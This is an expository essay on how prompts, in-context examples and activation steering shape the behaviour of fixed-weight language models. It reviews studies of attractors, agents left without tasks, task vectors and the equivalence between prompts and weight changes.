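Some researchers think that language models have attractors too, and that a model can settle into a manner of answering that is hard to change. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a way to test this. The test compares how hard it is to push a model into a behaviour, such as refusing or writing formally, with how hard it is to push it out again. The push is a vector added to the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while it processes a context. If $R_{in}$ and $R_{out}$ are the smallest pushes that work in each direction, the measure is

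$$A = \frac{R_{out}}{R_{in}}$$

Kelly derives a different prediction from each of four explanations for why a behaviour persists:

| Explanation | Predicted $A$ | How the behaviour ends as the push grows |
|---|---|---|
| The model only responds to its current context | About 1 | Gradually |
| Training reinforced starting the behaviour more than stopping it | Above 1, but only for behaviours such as refusal | Gradually |
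| Earlier replies in the context reinforce the behaviour | Above 1 | Gradually |
| The behaviour is an attractor | Above 1, even for neutral behaviours such as formality | Abruptly, past a threshold |

This is a proposal, and Kelly reports no measurements. He says existing evidence is consistent with attractors but doesn't establish them. That evidence includes a study by Dongre and colleagues, in which models' drift over long conversations levelled off instead of growing without limit.

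The four explanations are also less separate than the table suggests. A language model's next token always depends on its context and weights, so any attractors must be a feature of that dependence. The formula for $p(y \mid s, u; \theta)$ allows an attractor to be easier to enter than to leave, or the reverse, and allows changes to be abrupt. Kelly's strongest test is whether a model in the same state is harder to dislodge when it arrived there by a different route. But the model's probabilities are identical if the two contexts are identical, and if the contexts differ, the difference in the text may explain the result.

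Kelly describes the internal pattern associated with refusal as a control signal that shifts generation "without specifying its endpoint". Some prompts may work the same way, such as Grok's instruction "Be engaging", whereas "43 days" specifies part of the endpoint exactly.

### Agents without a task

If a model has strong tendencies of its own, they should be easiest to see when nobody tells it what to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, put six models in a scaffold with a memory, a way to message a human operator and no assignment. The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and the text a model produced at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. Szeider ran each model three times and found three patterns:

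| Model | Built a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 designed a variant of an algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote code to simulate it and looked for bugs. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and revised the experiment.

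All the models received the same system prompt, so it can't explain why GPT-5 built projects and Opus wrote philosophy. The weights are the most likely reason, although the models' settings also differed, including how much text they could produce at once. Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs from the same prompt more alike, so the three runs of each model are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. Even so, Grok showed all three patterns at temperature 0.

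The agents had no task, but their prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", told it "You exist in cycles" and asked it to leave private notes to itself. That wording makes a model more likely to write about itself. The operator's answers also affected what the agents did. One told a Gemini agent that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent chose emergence as its first topic. Szeider tried only one system prompt, so the results don't show which patterns would also appear under a different one.

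A second part of the study varied both the model and the text. Szeider gave each model the saved history of every run, including those of other models, and asked it to rate its level of experience from 1 to 10. The ratings don't show whether any model has experiences, but they show what affects such ratings. After reading GPT-5's histories, GPT-5 gave an average rating of 1.0 and Sonnet gave 7.3. Grok averaged 1.0 after reading its own histories and 9.3 after reading Sonnet's. A simple analysis of variance on the published averages attributes about half the variation to the model answering and nearly 30% to the history it read. The rest comes from particular combinations of model and history, and from chance.

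### Models talking to themselves

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model given minimal instructions, such as being told they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. Many conversations then moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, with phrases in Sanskrit, strings of emoji and finally nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. It said it hadn't intentionally trained the model to do this and had seen the same behaviour in other Claude models.

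The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave the model a task or role, including some harmful ones. This is some evidence of an attractor in the mathematical sense, since conversations with quite different beginnings ended in a similar way. But the much lower rate shows that the starting instructions mattered, at least over 50 turns.

Szeider's three runs of Opus 4.1, a later version, give partial support from outside Anthropic. In each run the model turned to the subject of its own nature, although it had no second copy to talk to. The run Szeider describes most fully ended with thoughts about finitude and meaning, after the operator mentioned being mortal.

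A language model's weights only determine probabilities for the next token given some input, so no experiment can show what the model does without any context. A tendency can be independent of prompts only in the sense that it appears under many different prompts. To test for such a tendency, researchers could rewrite Szeider's prompt without words such as "exist" and "yourself", or pair Claude with a different model, and count how often the same themes recur.

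Two copies of one model talking to each other can also amplify a tendency they share. If each copy replies slightly more effusively than the message it received, the effusiveness compounds. An increase of 5% per message, too small to notice in a single answer, would multiply the original level more than fourfold over 30 messages. The same tendency might never become visible when a shop's assistant talks to a customer with a late parcel, because the customer keeps bringing the conversation back to the parcel.

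## Whether examples in a prompt teach a task or only identify it

Besides giving instructions, a developer can put worked examples in a prompt. Suppose the online shop wants every incoming message labelled "positive" or "negative". It could show the model eight correctly labelled messages, followed by a ninth without a label. If the model labels the ninth correctly, the examples have changed its behaviour without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Despite the name, the examples may not have taught the model anything. Its training data probably included thousands of reviews with ratings, so it may have needed the examples only to identify the task.

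OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020 as a model that learns tasks from a few examples, and adding sample translations to its prompt did improve its translations from French. But in "Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" (2021), Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell found that well-worded prompts with no examples could do better than prompts with several. An instruction to translate can't teach a model French, so they concluded that the examples in such cases only locate a task the model has already learned. Their argument is convincing for French, since GPT-3 was trained on a lot of French text, but it leaves open what examples do when a task is new.

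### Inferring a latent concept

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues turned the idea into mathematics in "An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" (2021). Every document in the training text has some underlying concept, such as "film reviews with ratings" or "railway timetable", and a network that works out the concept will predict the next word better. It may treat a prompt as the start of one more document:

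$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)\, dc$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt, including the shop's eight examples and the ninth message, and $y$ is the label that comes next. The concept, $c$, is latent, so the model has to infer it. The term $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of a concept given the prompt, and $p(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability of the label if that concept is the right one. The integral averages the second term over all concepts, weighting each by the first.

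By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the concept's prior, its probability before the model has read the prompt. Suppose there are only two concepts: "sentiment", under which nine labels in ten match the tone of the message, and "no pattern", under which half do. If the prior for sentiment is 10%, each correctly labelled example multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After four such examples the probability of sentiment is 54%, and after eight it is 92%. The model would then label a happy ninth message "positive" with probability 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.5, or about 87%.

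Xie et al. trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts of this kind, and the networks began to pick up tasks from examples. How many examples a model needs depends on its prior, and steering its activations can also change the number. But a concept with a prior of zero stays at zero probability however many examples the prompt contains. On this account, examples can only select among tasks the model already treats as possible, which is one of the most exact statements of the trigger view.

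### Random labels and reversed labels

If examples only identify a task, their labels may not need to be correct. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in "Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (2022) by giving models, including GPT-3, 16 examples of each task with random labels in place of the correct ones. Accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points. It fell further when they replaced the label words with unrelated English words, or replaced the example texts with text from an unrelated source. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what sort of text to expect and which labels to choose from.

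The arithmetic above shows a difficulty with taking this result as support for the latent-concept account, as many people did. About four of eight random labels would match the tone of their messages. Each match multiplies the odds on sentiment by 1.8 and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.2, so a model that treated every label as evidence would lower the probability of the sentiment concept from 10% to about 0.2% and stop classifying by sentiment. Min's result therefore fits the account only if something else in the prompt, such as a column of reviews each followed by "positive" or "negative", identifies the task so strongly that individual labels have little effect.

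In "Larger language models do in-context learning differently" (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the examples instead of assigning labels at random, so that happy messages were "negative" and complaints were "positive". They scored the answers by the ordinary labels, so a model that follows the examples scores below 50% on a two-way task. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary labels, while the largest ones followed the examples. The accuracy of one OpenAI model dropped from about 90% to a little over 20%, which shows that a few lines of text overrode its strong expectations about the word "positive".

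Reversing labels is still an easy change. People say the opposite of what they mean in jokes and games, so "sentiment, reversed" could itself be a concept with a low prior probability, which only large models can find. Wei's study also found that instruction tuning strengthened models' reliance on the ordinary meaning of label words more than it improved their ability to learn new labels. The shop would probably do better to invent a word than to give an existing one an unusual meaning in its prompt.

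### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two things that examples might do. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it knows and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it acquires from the examples a mapping from inputs to labels that training didn't supply. If only recognition is at work, it makes no difference which label goes with which input. Writing $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the example inputs and their labels, and $x_{\text{test}}$ for the new input,

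$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The right-hand side contains the inputs and the labels but not the pairing between them. To measure each ability, the researchers wrote the same examples in three ways, which would look like this for two of the shop's messages:

| Condition | "Lovely shoes, thank you" | "My parcel never came" | What the model can use |
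|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | positive | negative | The familiar label words and the pairing |
| Random | negative | negative | The familiar label words only |
| Abstract | 1 | 0 | The pairing only |

The abstract prompts also left out any description of the task. Because models already tend to associate 0 with "negative", Pan and colleagues randomly reassigned numbers to classes for every test question. They tested the three conditions on 16 classification datasets with three families of models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

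With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, did about ten percentage points better than guessing. With abstract labels, small models did poorly and extra examples didn't help them, but large models improved steeply with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words. The results also explain why Min's study found that random labels had so little effect. Most of its experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer with 16 examples, and random labels lower accuracy more in larger models.

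The abstract condition shows that large models get some information from the pairing, but not much. A model that can already tell happy messages from complaints only has to find out which of the two is called 1, which is one bit in the measure of causal specificity that Griffiths and his co-authors proposed. For a dataset with four topics there are 24 possible assignments, or about 4.6 bits. The examples also have to show which distinction matters, since the same messages could be sorted by length or politeness, but the model learned the distinction itself in training. Pan and colleagues found a flatter curve when the distinction was harder to draw, as in judging whether one sentence implies another. This suggests that a model's ability to learn new names depends on how well it already grasps what they name.

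Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, studied how the two abilities develop. They took 11 models with published copies saved at different points in pretraining, and measured each copy's accuracy with random labels and with abstract labels. They counted two successive copies as showing competition if one accuracy rose and the other fell, each by more than one percentage point. All the models they compared showed some competition, and a few showed it more than half the time. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at ordinary in-context learning (correlation −0.591).

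The evidence that the two abilities compete is weaker than it looks. Two abilities that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. In one of the models, MiniCPM-2B, accuracy with correct labels rose in 78% of the periods in which the two abilities competed, so competition isn't always harmful. The measurements better support a more modest claim, that recognition and learning can change separately within a single model. The model may benefit more from the familiar words in a prompt at one stage of training and more from the pairing of inputs with labels at another.

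### Learning a language from a book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. For "A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book" (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models parts of a linguist's grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how much their sequences of letters overlapped with those of a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Later models that could take in the whole book at once came close to the human scores.

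This is a much better case of learning than renaming two classes, because a model can't recognise the meaning of a Kalamang word it has never seen. A grammar book contains both explanations and example sentences, and in "Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?" (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested which of them improved translation. Nearly all the improvement came from the example sentences. The explanations of grammar added very little, though they were more useful for grammatical tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

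That finding is awkward for the specification view, because the explanations are the part of the book most like a system prompt. It doesn't support the trigger view either, because the sentence pairs gave the models words and constructions that weren't in the weights, and so did more than cue what the models already knew.

### Invented laws and manuals

Benchmarks from 2026 deliberately put new material in the context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 500 contexts written by experts, with 1,899 tasks in total. The contexts include the legal system of an invented country, the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones, and real definitions that the experts had altered. Each task has an average of 16.6 requirements, and a model must meet all of them to solve it. The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

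When Dou and colleagues removed the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so nearly all its success had depended on what the context contained. By contrast, Min's random labels removed the correct pairing of inputs and labels but barely lowered the models' scores. When the models in Dou's study applied the invented country's precedents, they weren't recalling them from training.

Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved finding and applying explicit regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on invented mathematical systems. The models also scored about six percentage points lower when they had to work out a law from data or reason inside a simulated environment than when the context stated the rules. In the Kalamang result, by contrast, examples were more useful than rules. The results probably differ because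 a translated sentence includes words that the model can reuse, whereas a table of measurements doesn't include the law that produced them.

A failure on this benchmark doesn't always mean that a model failed to learn. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have had about a 1% chance of solving a task with the average number of requirements. More than half of the requirements are local rules about the form or procedure of the answer. In one example, a model has to find gaps in a stream of numbered events, and a rule elsewhere in the 40,000-token context gives the exact warning that the log must contain. A model that finds the gap but words the warning differently gets no credit. Among tasks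 that GPT-5.1 failed by a single requirement, three quarters of the missed requirements were local rules of this kind.

Zhong and colleagues then built a scaffold that asks the model to list the rules in the context before it answers, then check and repair its draft against the list. The full scaffold raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, and the listing step alone raised it to 26.09%. The lists covered 94.4% of the local rules that graders used to judge the answers. The scaffold adds no information about the task, so the model could evidently extract the rules all along. The researchers' conclusion matches the trigger view: "The capability exists, but is not reliably exercised." Yet when they shuffled the lists, scores fell below those of the plain prompt. The request to list the rules triggered a general ability, but the gain depended on the rules themselves, which came from the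 context.

In October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still gave 28.1% as the best reported result on the benchmark. A model from late 2025 achieved that score, so it is little evidence of what the strongest current models can do. Scores also depend on which model grades the answers. In *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), with GPT-5.4 as the grader, GPT-5.4 solved 3.73% of the tasks and Google's Gemini Pro solved 6.56%. The paper attributes these low scores partly to formatting errors and perhaps to strict grading. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much models can learn from context, though comparing scores with and without the context doesn't depend on their exact values.

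Everyday material is no easier for models. A companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses group chats, scattered notes and activity logs, and the best model tested, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks. Models often lost track of who was who in a group chat. Much of what these tasks require looks more like careful reading than learning. *CLBench-V* (2026), a version with images, separates the two by sorting tasks according to whether the model has to find evidence, apply new information, or acquire new knowledge and transfer it. The shop's 43-day refund period would belong in the second group, since the model already understands refunds and only needs the number.

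### Is learning from context triggered too?

A defender of the trigger view can accept all these results and still argue that training put the ability to learn from context in the weights. The sentiment labels, the Kalamang sentences and the invented laws would then all trigger the same ability. Pan and colleagues allow for this view when they say that a model might learn a new mapping by relating it to concepts from pretraining, which one could consider "an advanced form" of task recognition.

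The reply is right that the ability to learn from examples isn't in the prompt, because small models given the same abstract examples learned nothing from them. Developers can also try to strengthen this ability, as *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) does by training on altered versions of public documents. Dou and colleagues similarly distinguish the new knowledge, which comes from the context, from the reasoning needed to use it, which comes from the model.

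But a model can be able to learn mappings without knowing any particular one. In Pan's abstract condition, a random draw decided for each question whether 1 meant "positive" or "negative". The draw took place after training had ended, so the weights couldn't contain the result. A model that answers correctly more often than chance must have got the assignment from the prompt. The same holds for the meaning of a Kalamang word that appears nowhere in the training text.

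If a model's prior covers every mapping that a prompt could describe, locating a task is the same thing as learning it from evidence. The latent-concept formula allows both assignments to be among the model's possible concepts, with the examples only locating one of them, provided the prior gives some probability to every assignment. But Reynolds and McDonell meant something different by "located", since they were talking about translation from French, which GPT-3 had practised.

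Fodor's distinction between triggering and learning also counts against the reply. In the formula, each example is evidence for or against a hypothesis about the task, so examples that work as Xie and his co-authors propose aren't triggers in Fodor's sense, even when the task isn't new to the model. Fodor did think that a learner must already be able to represent any hypothesis it tests, which is why he took most concepts to be innate. Most psychologists rejected that conclusion for people and continued to describe a child who works out what "dog" means as learning the word.

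The reply does establish that a prompt can teach only what the weights make learnable. Arbitrary symbols were harder for Pan's models than numbers or letters, and invented mathematics was harder than invented regulations. Whether some carefully chosen prompt could get round such limits is a separate mathematical question. If the shop invents four codes for returned goods and shows the model a few examples of each, the model relies on its training to tell a broken zip from a wrong size and on the prompt to learn that a broken zip is code 3. If the shop swaps codes 3 and 4 in the examples, a capable model will swap them in its answers.

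## What a prompt changes inside the network

When the shop swaps codes 3 and 4 in its examples, the model's answers change without any change to its weights, so the difference must lie in the activations, the network's temporary values. Researchers can copy these values from one run to another, or overwrite them, to test what a prompt contributes without relying only on the model's replies.

### How later tokens use a prompt

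A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings information from earlier positions into the vector at each position. The second, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. A system prompt can therefore affect later tokens only through attention.

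The attention part of a layer consists of several units called heads. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, set out the calculation for a single head. Let $h$ be the vector of the current token and $h_j$ the vector of token $j$ in the context. The head multiplies these by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q = W_Q h \qquad k_j = W_K h_j \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

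It then compares the query with each key and outputs a weighted average of the values:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. A token's key determines how much attention it gets, and its value determines what it contributes. If a context has two tokens, with $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, the output is three quarters of the first value plus one quarter of the second. When the shop's model processes "charged me twice", some head may give a high score to "billing disputes" in the system prompt and pass on those tokens' values.

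The three matrices stay fixed, but a different prompt produces different keys and values. Since only earlier tokens affect a token's vector, a system prompt at the start produces the same keys and values in every customer's conversation, and software often saves them for reuse. This makes the prompt a little more like a thermostat's wiring than it seemed when the software appeared to supply it again with each message. But a value is the product of a token's vector and a trained matrix, so the calculation alone doesn't favour either view.

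### A task in a single vector

In 2023 two groups found that a prompt's examples can produce a compact representation inside the model that still works when the examples are removed. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". They first ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy word, "Plum", and copied a middle layer's vector at the final arrow. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and inserted that vector. Because "Plum" had taken the place of "Corn" in the first run, the vector couldn't contain anything about corn.

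Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. Without the vector or the examples, the models reached only 10 to 20%. Hendel and colleagues also tested the vector against conflicting examples. When the examples showed how to pick the last item in a list and the pasted vector came from a prompt for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

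Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, restored the normal output of one head at a time, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they chose the ten with the largest effect and added up those heads' average outputs for each task. They call the sum a function vector. Adding it to the model's activations had these effects, averaged over six tasks:

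| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it.

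Todd and colleagues use the language of the trigger view when they write that a function vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure" rather than performing the task itself. Their evidence is that the vector has little effect when they add it in the late layers, which suggests that those layers normally carry out the procedure. The vector for capital cities also supports the trigger view. It is an average over many prompts, so when the model answers "Paris" for France and France was in none of those prompts, the name must have come from the weights.

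However, the models had practised all these tasks in training, such as translating words or forming plurals. Pan and colleagues call this task recognition. These results don't show that a vector merely triggers an existing capacity when the prompt contains a new mapping, such as the shop's four codes for returned goods, because the vector would then have to contain the codes too. Hendel and colleagues warn that complex tasks may not fit into a single vector.

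Later work has made the idea of a task vector more precise. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it brings accuracy close to what the model achieves with examples and above what it achieves without them. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that task vectors also appear in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data, so they don't depend on natural language. It proposes that a task vector is a kind of composite example, formed as a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, but says that how these vectors arise and work is still poorly understood.

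### Rewriting a context as a change of weights

Changing a model's weights could have the same effect on its output as adding a prompt. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 3, and adding a prompt raises the input from 2 to 4. The output is then 12. The network would also output 12 without the prompt if its weight were 6.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a version of this for a transformer layer. Let $x$ be the current token and $C$ the context. Write $A(x)$ for the output of attention without the context, $A(C,x)$ for its output with the context, and $W$ for the first matrix of weights in the feed-forward network. The context changes the input to $W$ by

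$$\delta = A(C,x) - A(x)$$

The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that makes the new matrix do to $A(x)$ what the old one does to $A(C,x)$. This means that $\Delta W$ has to turn $A(x)$ into $W\delta$, the part that is missing. Many matrices would do, and the smallest (the one whose squared entries have the lowest sum) is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $A(x)$ gives $W\delta$, because $A(x)^{\top}A(x)$ equals the denominator. The matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Adding it to $W$ changes the output only for inputs with a component along $A(x)$.

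The proof assumes that $A(x)$ isn't zero and that the feed-forward network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. Its simplest form covers only one layer and omits the connections that carry a token's vector past the attention and feed-forward parts. Dherin and colleagues handle those connections by also changing a second set of parameters. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula to every token position, to later layers and to a standard step that rescales the vectors. They tested it on small transformers that fit straight lines to data.

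Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to real language models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. One of their prompts asked Google's Gemma 3 to give a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt, computed the equivalent weight change before each new token, and checked which token the altered model rated most likely. With high-precision arithmetic, that token always matched the original model's with the prompt. With the lower-precision arithmetic common in practice, it matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%.

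The equivalence between a prompt and a change of weights is too general to show that the contrast between specifying behaviour and triggering existing capacities is false. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. A prompt given to an untrained network neither specifies nor triggers anything useful, so we can't use the equivalence to determine which of the two happens in a trained network.

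The change of weights also doesn't replace the prompt as an explanation. Computing $\delta$ requires first running attention on the context, so the formula only expresses the prompt's effect in another form. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that the equivalence doesn't show that the model carries out any of them. Dherin and colleagues call the changes implicit because no computer performs them.

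They also show that adding tokens one by one to a context can be written as gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, but they acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can take that form. Their experiments offer some evidence beyond the algebra. They put examples of a straight line in a small transformer's context, then trained it further on the same examples. The explicit changes from training and the implicit changes from the context pointed in similar directions and reduced the error at similar rates. That result is about lines and may not hold for a shop's instructions.

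The equivalence does rule out the argument that, because prompts leave the weights unchanged, they can only trigger capacities already there. For any single next token, some change to the weights would have had exactly the same effect as the prompt. The practical difference is how long the change lasts. Ordinary training changes the weights for every later input, whereas the implicit change depends on the current token, so each new token needs a new change.

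Researchers are trying to close that gap. Dherin and colleagues averaged the changes for up to 100 inputs into one permanent "thought patch". In a one-layer network, the patch's error on new inputs fell as they averaged over more inputs. Goldwaser and colleagues say related work has absorbed complex prompts this way. If the shop could turn its system prompt into such a patch, the three-sentence limit would be in the weights, but the shop would still have chosen the number three.

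### Examples and steering on one scale

Pasting in a function vector is one form of activation steering, in which researchers control a model by altering its activations directly. A common method uses two sets of texts, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't. The difference between the model's average activations on the two sets gives a direction $d$. While the model runs, the software replaces an activation $v$ with $v + m d$, where $m$ sets the strength of the change.

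Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined steering with examples. They extend the latent-concept account, in which each example adds evidence for a concept, by proposing that steering changes the concept's prior. With $N$ examples, the log odds of the concept (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it is absent) are

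$$L = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ represents the original prior, $a$ the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each further example counts for less than the one before. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, turns the log odds into the probability that the model behaves as the concept predicts:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

Take invented values of $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and a push that adds 2 to the log odds:

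| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |

The push lowers the number of examples needed to reach a 50% probability from 16 to 4. It has a large effect on the probability except when that is already near 0 or 1, so behaviour can shift abruptly even though the log odds change smoothly. An abrupt change is one of the signs of an attractor in Kelly's proposed test, but this formula produces steep changes without an attractor.

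To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questionnaires in which each item asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The context contained up to 128 earlier items, all answered to match one outlook, such as the belief that life has no meaning. They measured the probability of "Yes" and "No" at 33 steering strengths, including zero, and fitted the formula's four constants. At strengths left out of the fitting, predictions correlated with measurements at 0.98 on average across five questionnaires. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for answers matching the outlook to become more likely than not, and these predictions correlated with the measured numbers at 0.97.

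The formula also worked when the task didn't involve an outlook. In one task, the model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, using examples in which the three labels had been swapped around. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more examples than in the questionnaires. For traits the model already tends to claim, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

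These correlations are a little less impressive than they look. Many of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the formula mostly interpolated between measured values. The constants also describe averages over many prompts. Since the prior and the evidence are both just numbers added in log odds, the fit supports the claim that the two effects add up more strongly than the claim that a network stores a prior anywhere. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards chance, and steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini.

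If the effects do add up, steering can replace a dozen examples without adding any words to the prompt. This supports the trigger view because it suggests that those examples moved the model towards a concept it already represented. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that steering can't change a model's belief in a concept it doesn't represent at all. The permuted labels support the specification view, as Pan's arbitrary numbers did, because the prompt determines which mapping becomes more probable.

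### What steering needs from the context

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that the effect of steering depends heavily on the context, whereas Bigelow and colleagues assume that it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the input. Shafran and Geva steered four models towards 50 concepts and measured the probability of words associated with each. When those words already fit the context poorly, steering had 95% less effect. The direction that best promoted a concept also varied with the context, and steering towards a concept could even suppress it.

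As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were most likely before steering. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, such as Llama 3.1's, that is 3,200 tokens, so the model can still say many different things. Steering in random directions was restricted in the same way, which suggests that the restriction comes from the context and not from the concept.

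The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. In a questionnaire that asks for "Yes" or "No", both words are already likely, so Shafran and Geva would expect steering to work well. Steering is harder when an assistant is in the middle of a sentence about a late parcel, because the prompt and the conversation have already determined which words are plausible, and steering mostly affects which of them the model produces.

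Zhu and Zhu proved that steering an existing token can exactly reproduce the effect of adding a prompt token at a single attention head. This requires that some change to the existing token's vector alters its key, and so the attention it gets, without altering its value. If the existing token has an attention weight of 1 and the prompt token has a weight of 3, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value that blends the two tokens' values in the ratio of one to three. The match is exact for one family of later tokens, and for others the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from that family. Longer prompts are generally harder to match. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect throughout a model.

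They also tested a method called Prefix Steering, which pushes the activations for only a few tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply, with less damage to the model's other abilities. It also influenced the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

Zhu and Zhu's explanation for why a brief push has a lasting effect applies equally to words in a prompt, so the lasting effect doesn't by itself show that the push is a trigger. The altered token leaves altered keys and values that later tokens use, and the text the model then writes becomes part of its context. Zhu and Zhu also need the prompt token's own vector to calculate the push for their exact match, so in that case the steering copies the prompt's contribution and doesn't show that the model could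 have done without it.

The shop might well be able to replace a prompt line asking for courtesy with a vector computed from polite replies. But to replace "Customers may return goods within 43 days", its engineers would have to get the number into the vector, most easily by running the model on a text that contains it.

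## What prompts can and cannot make a fixed model do

When a prompt doesn't work, the person who wrote it can't tell whether a different wording would work or whether none would. Theorems about prompting seem to contradict each other on this. Some show that a single network with fixed weights can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt, while others show that prompts can't teach a fixed network certain tasks, however long the prompt.

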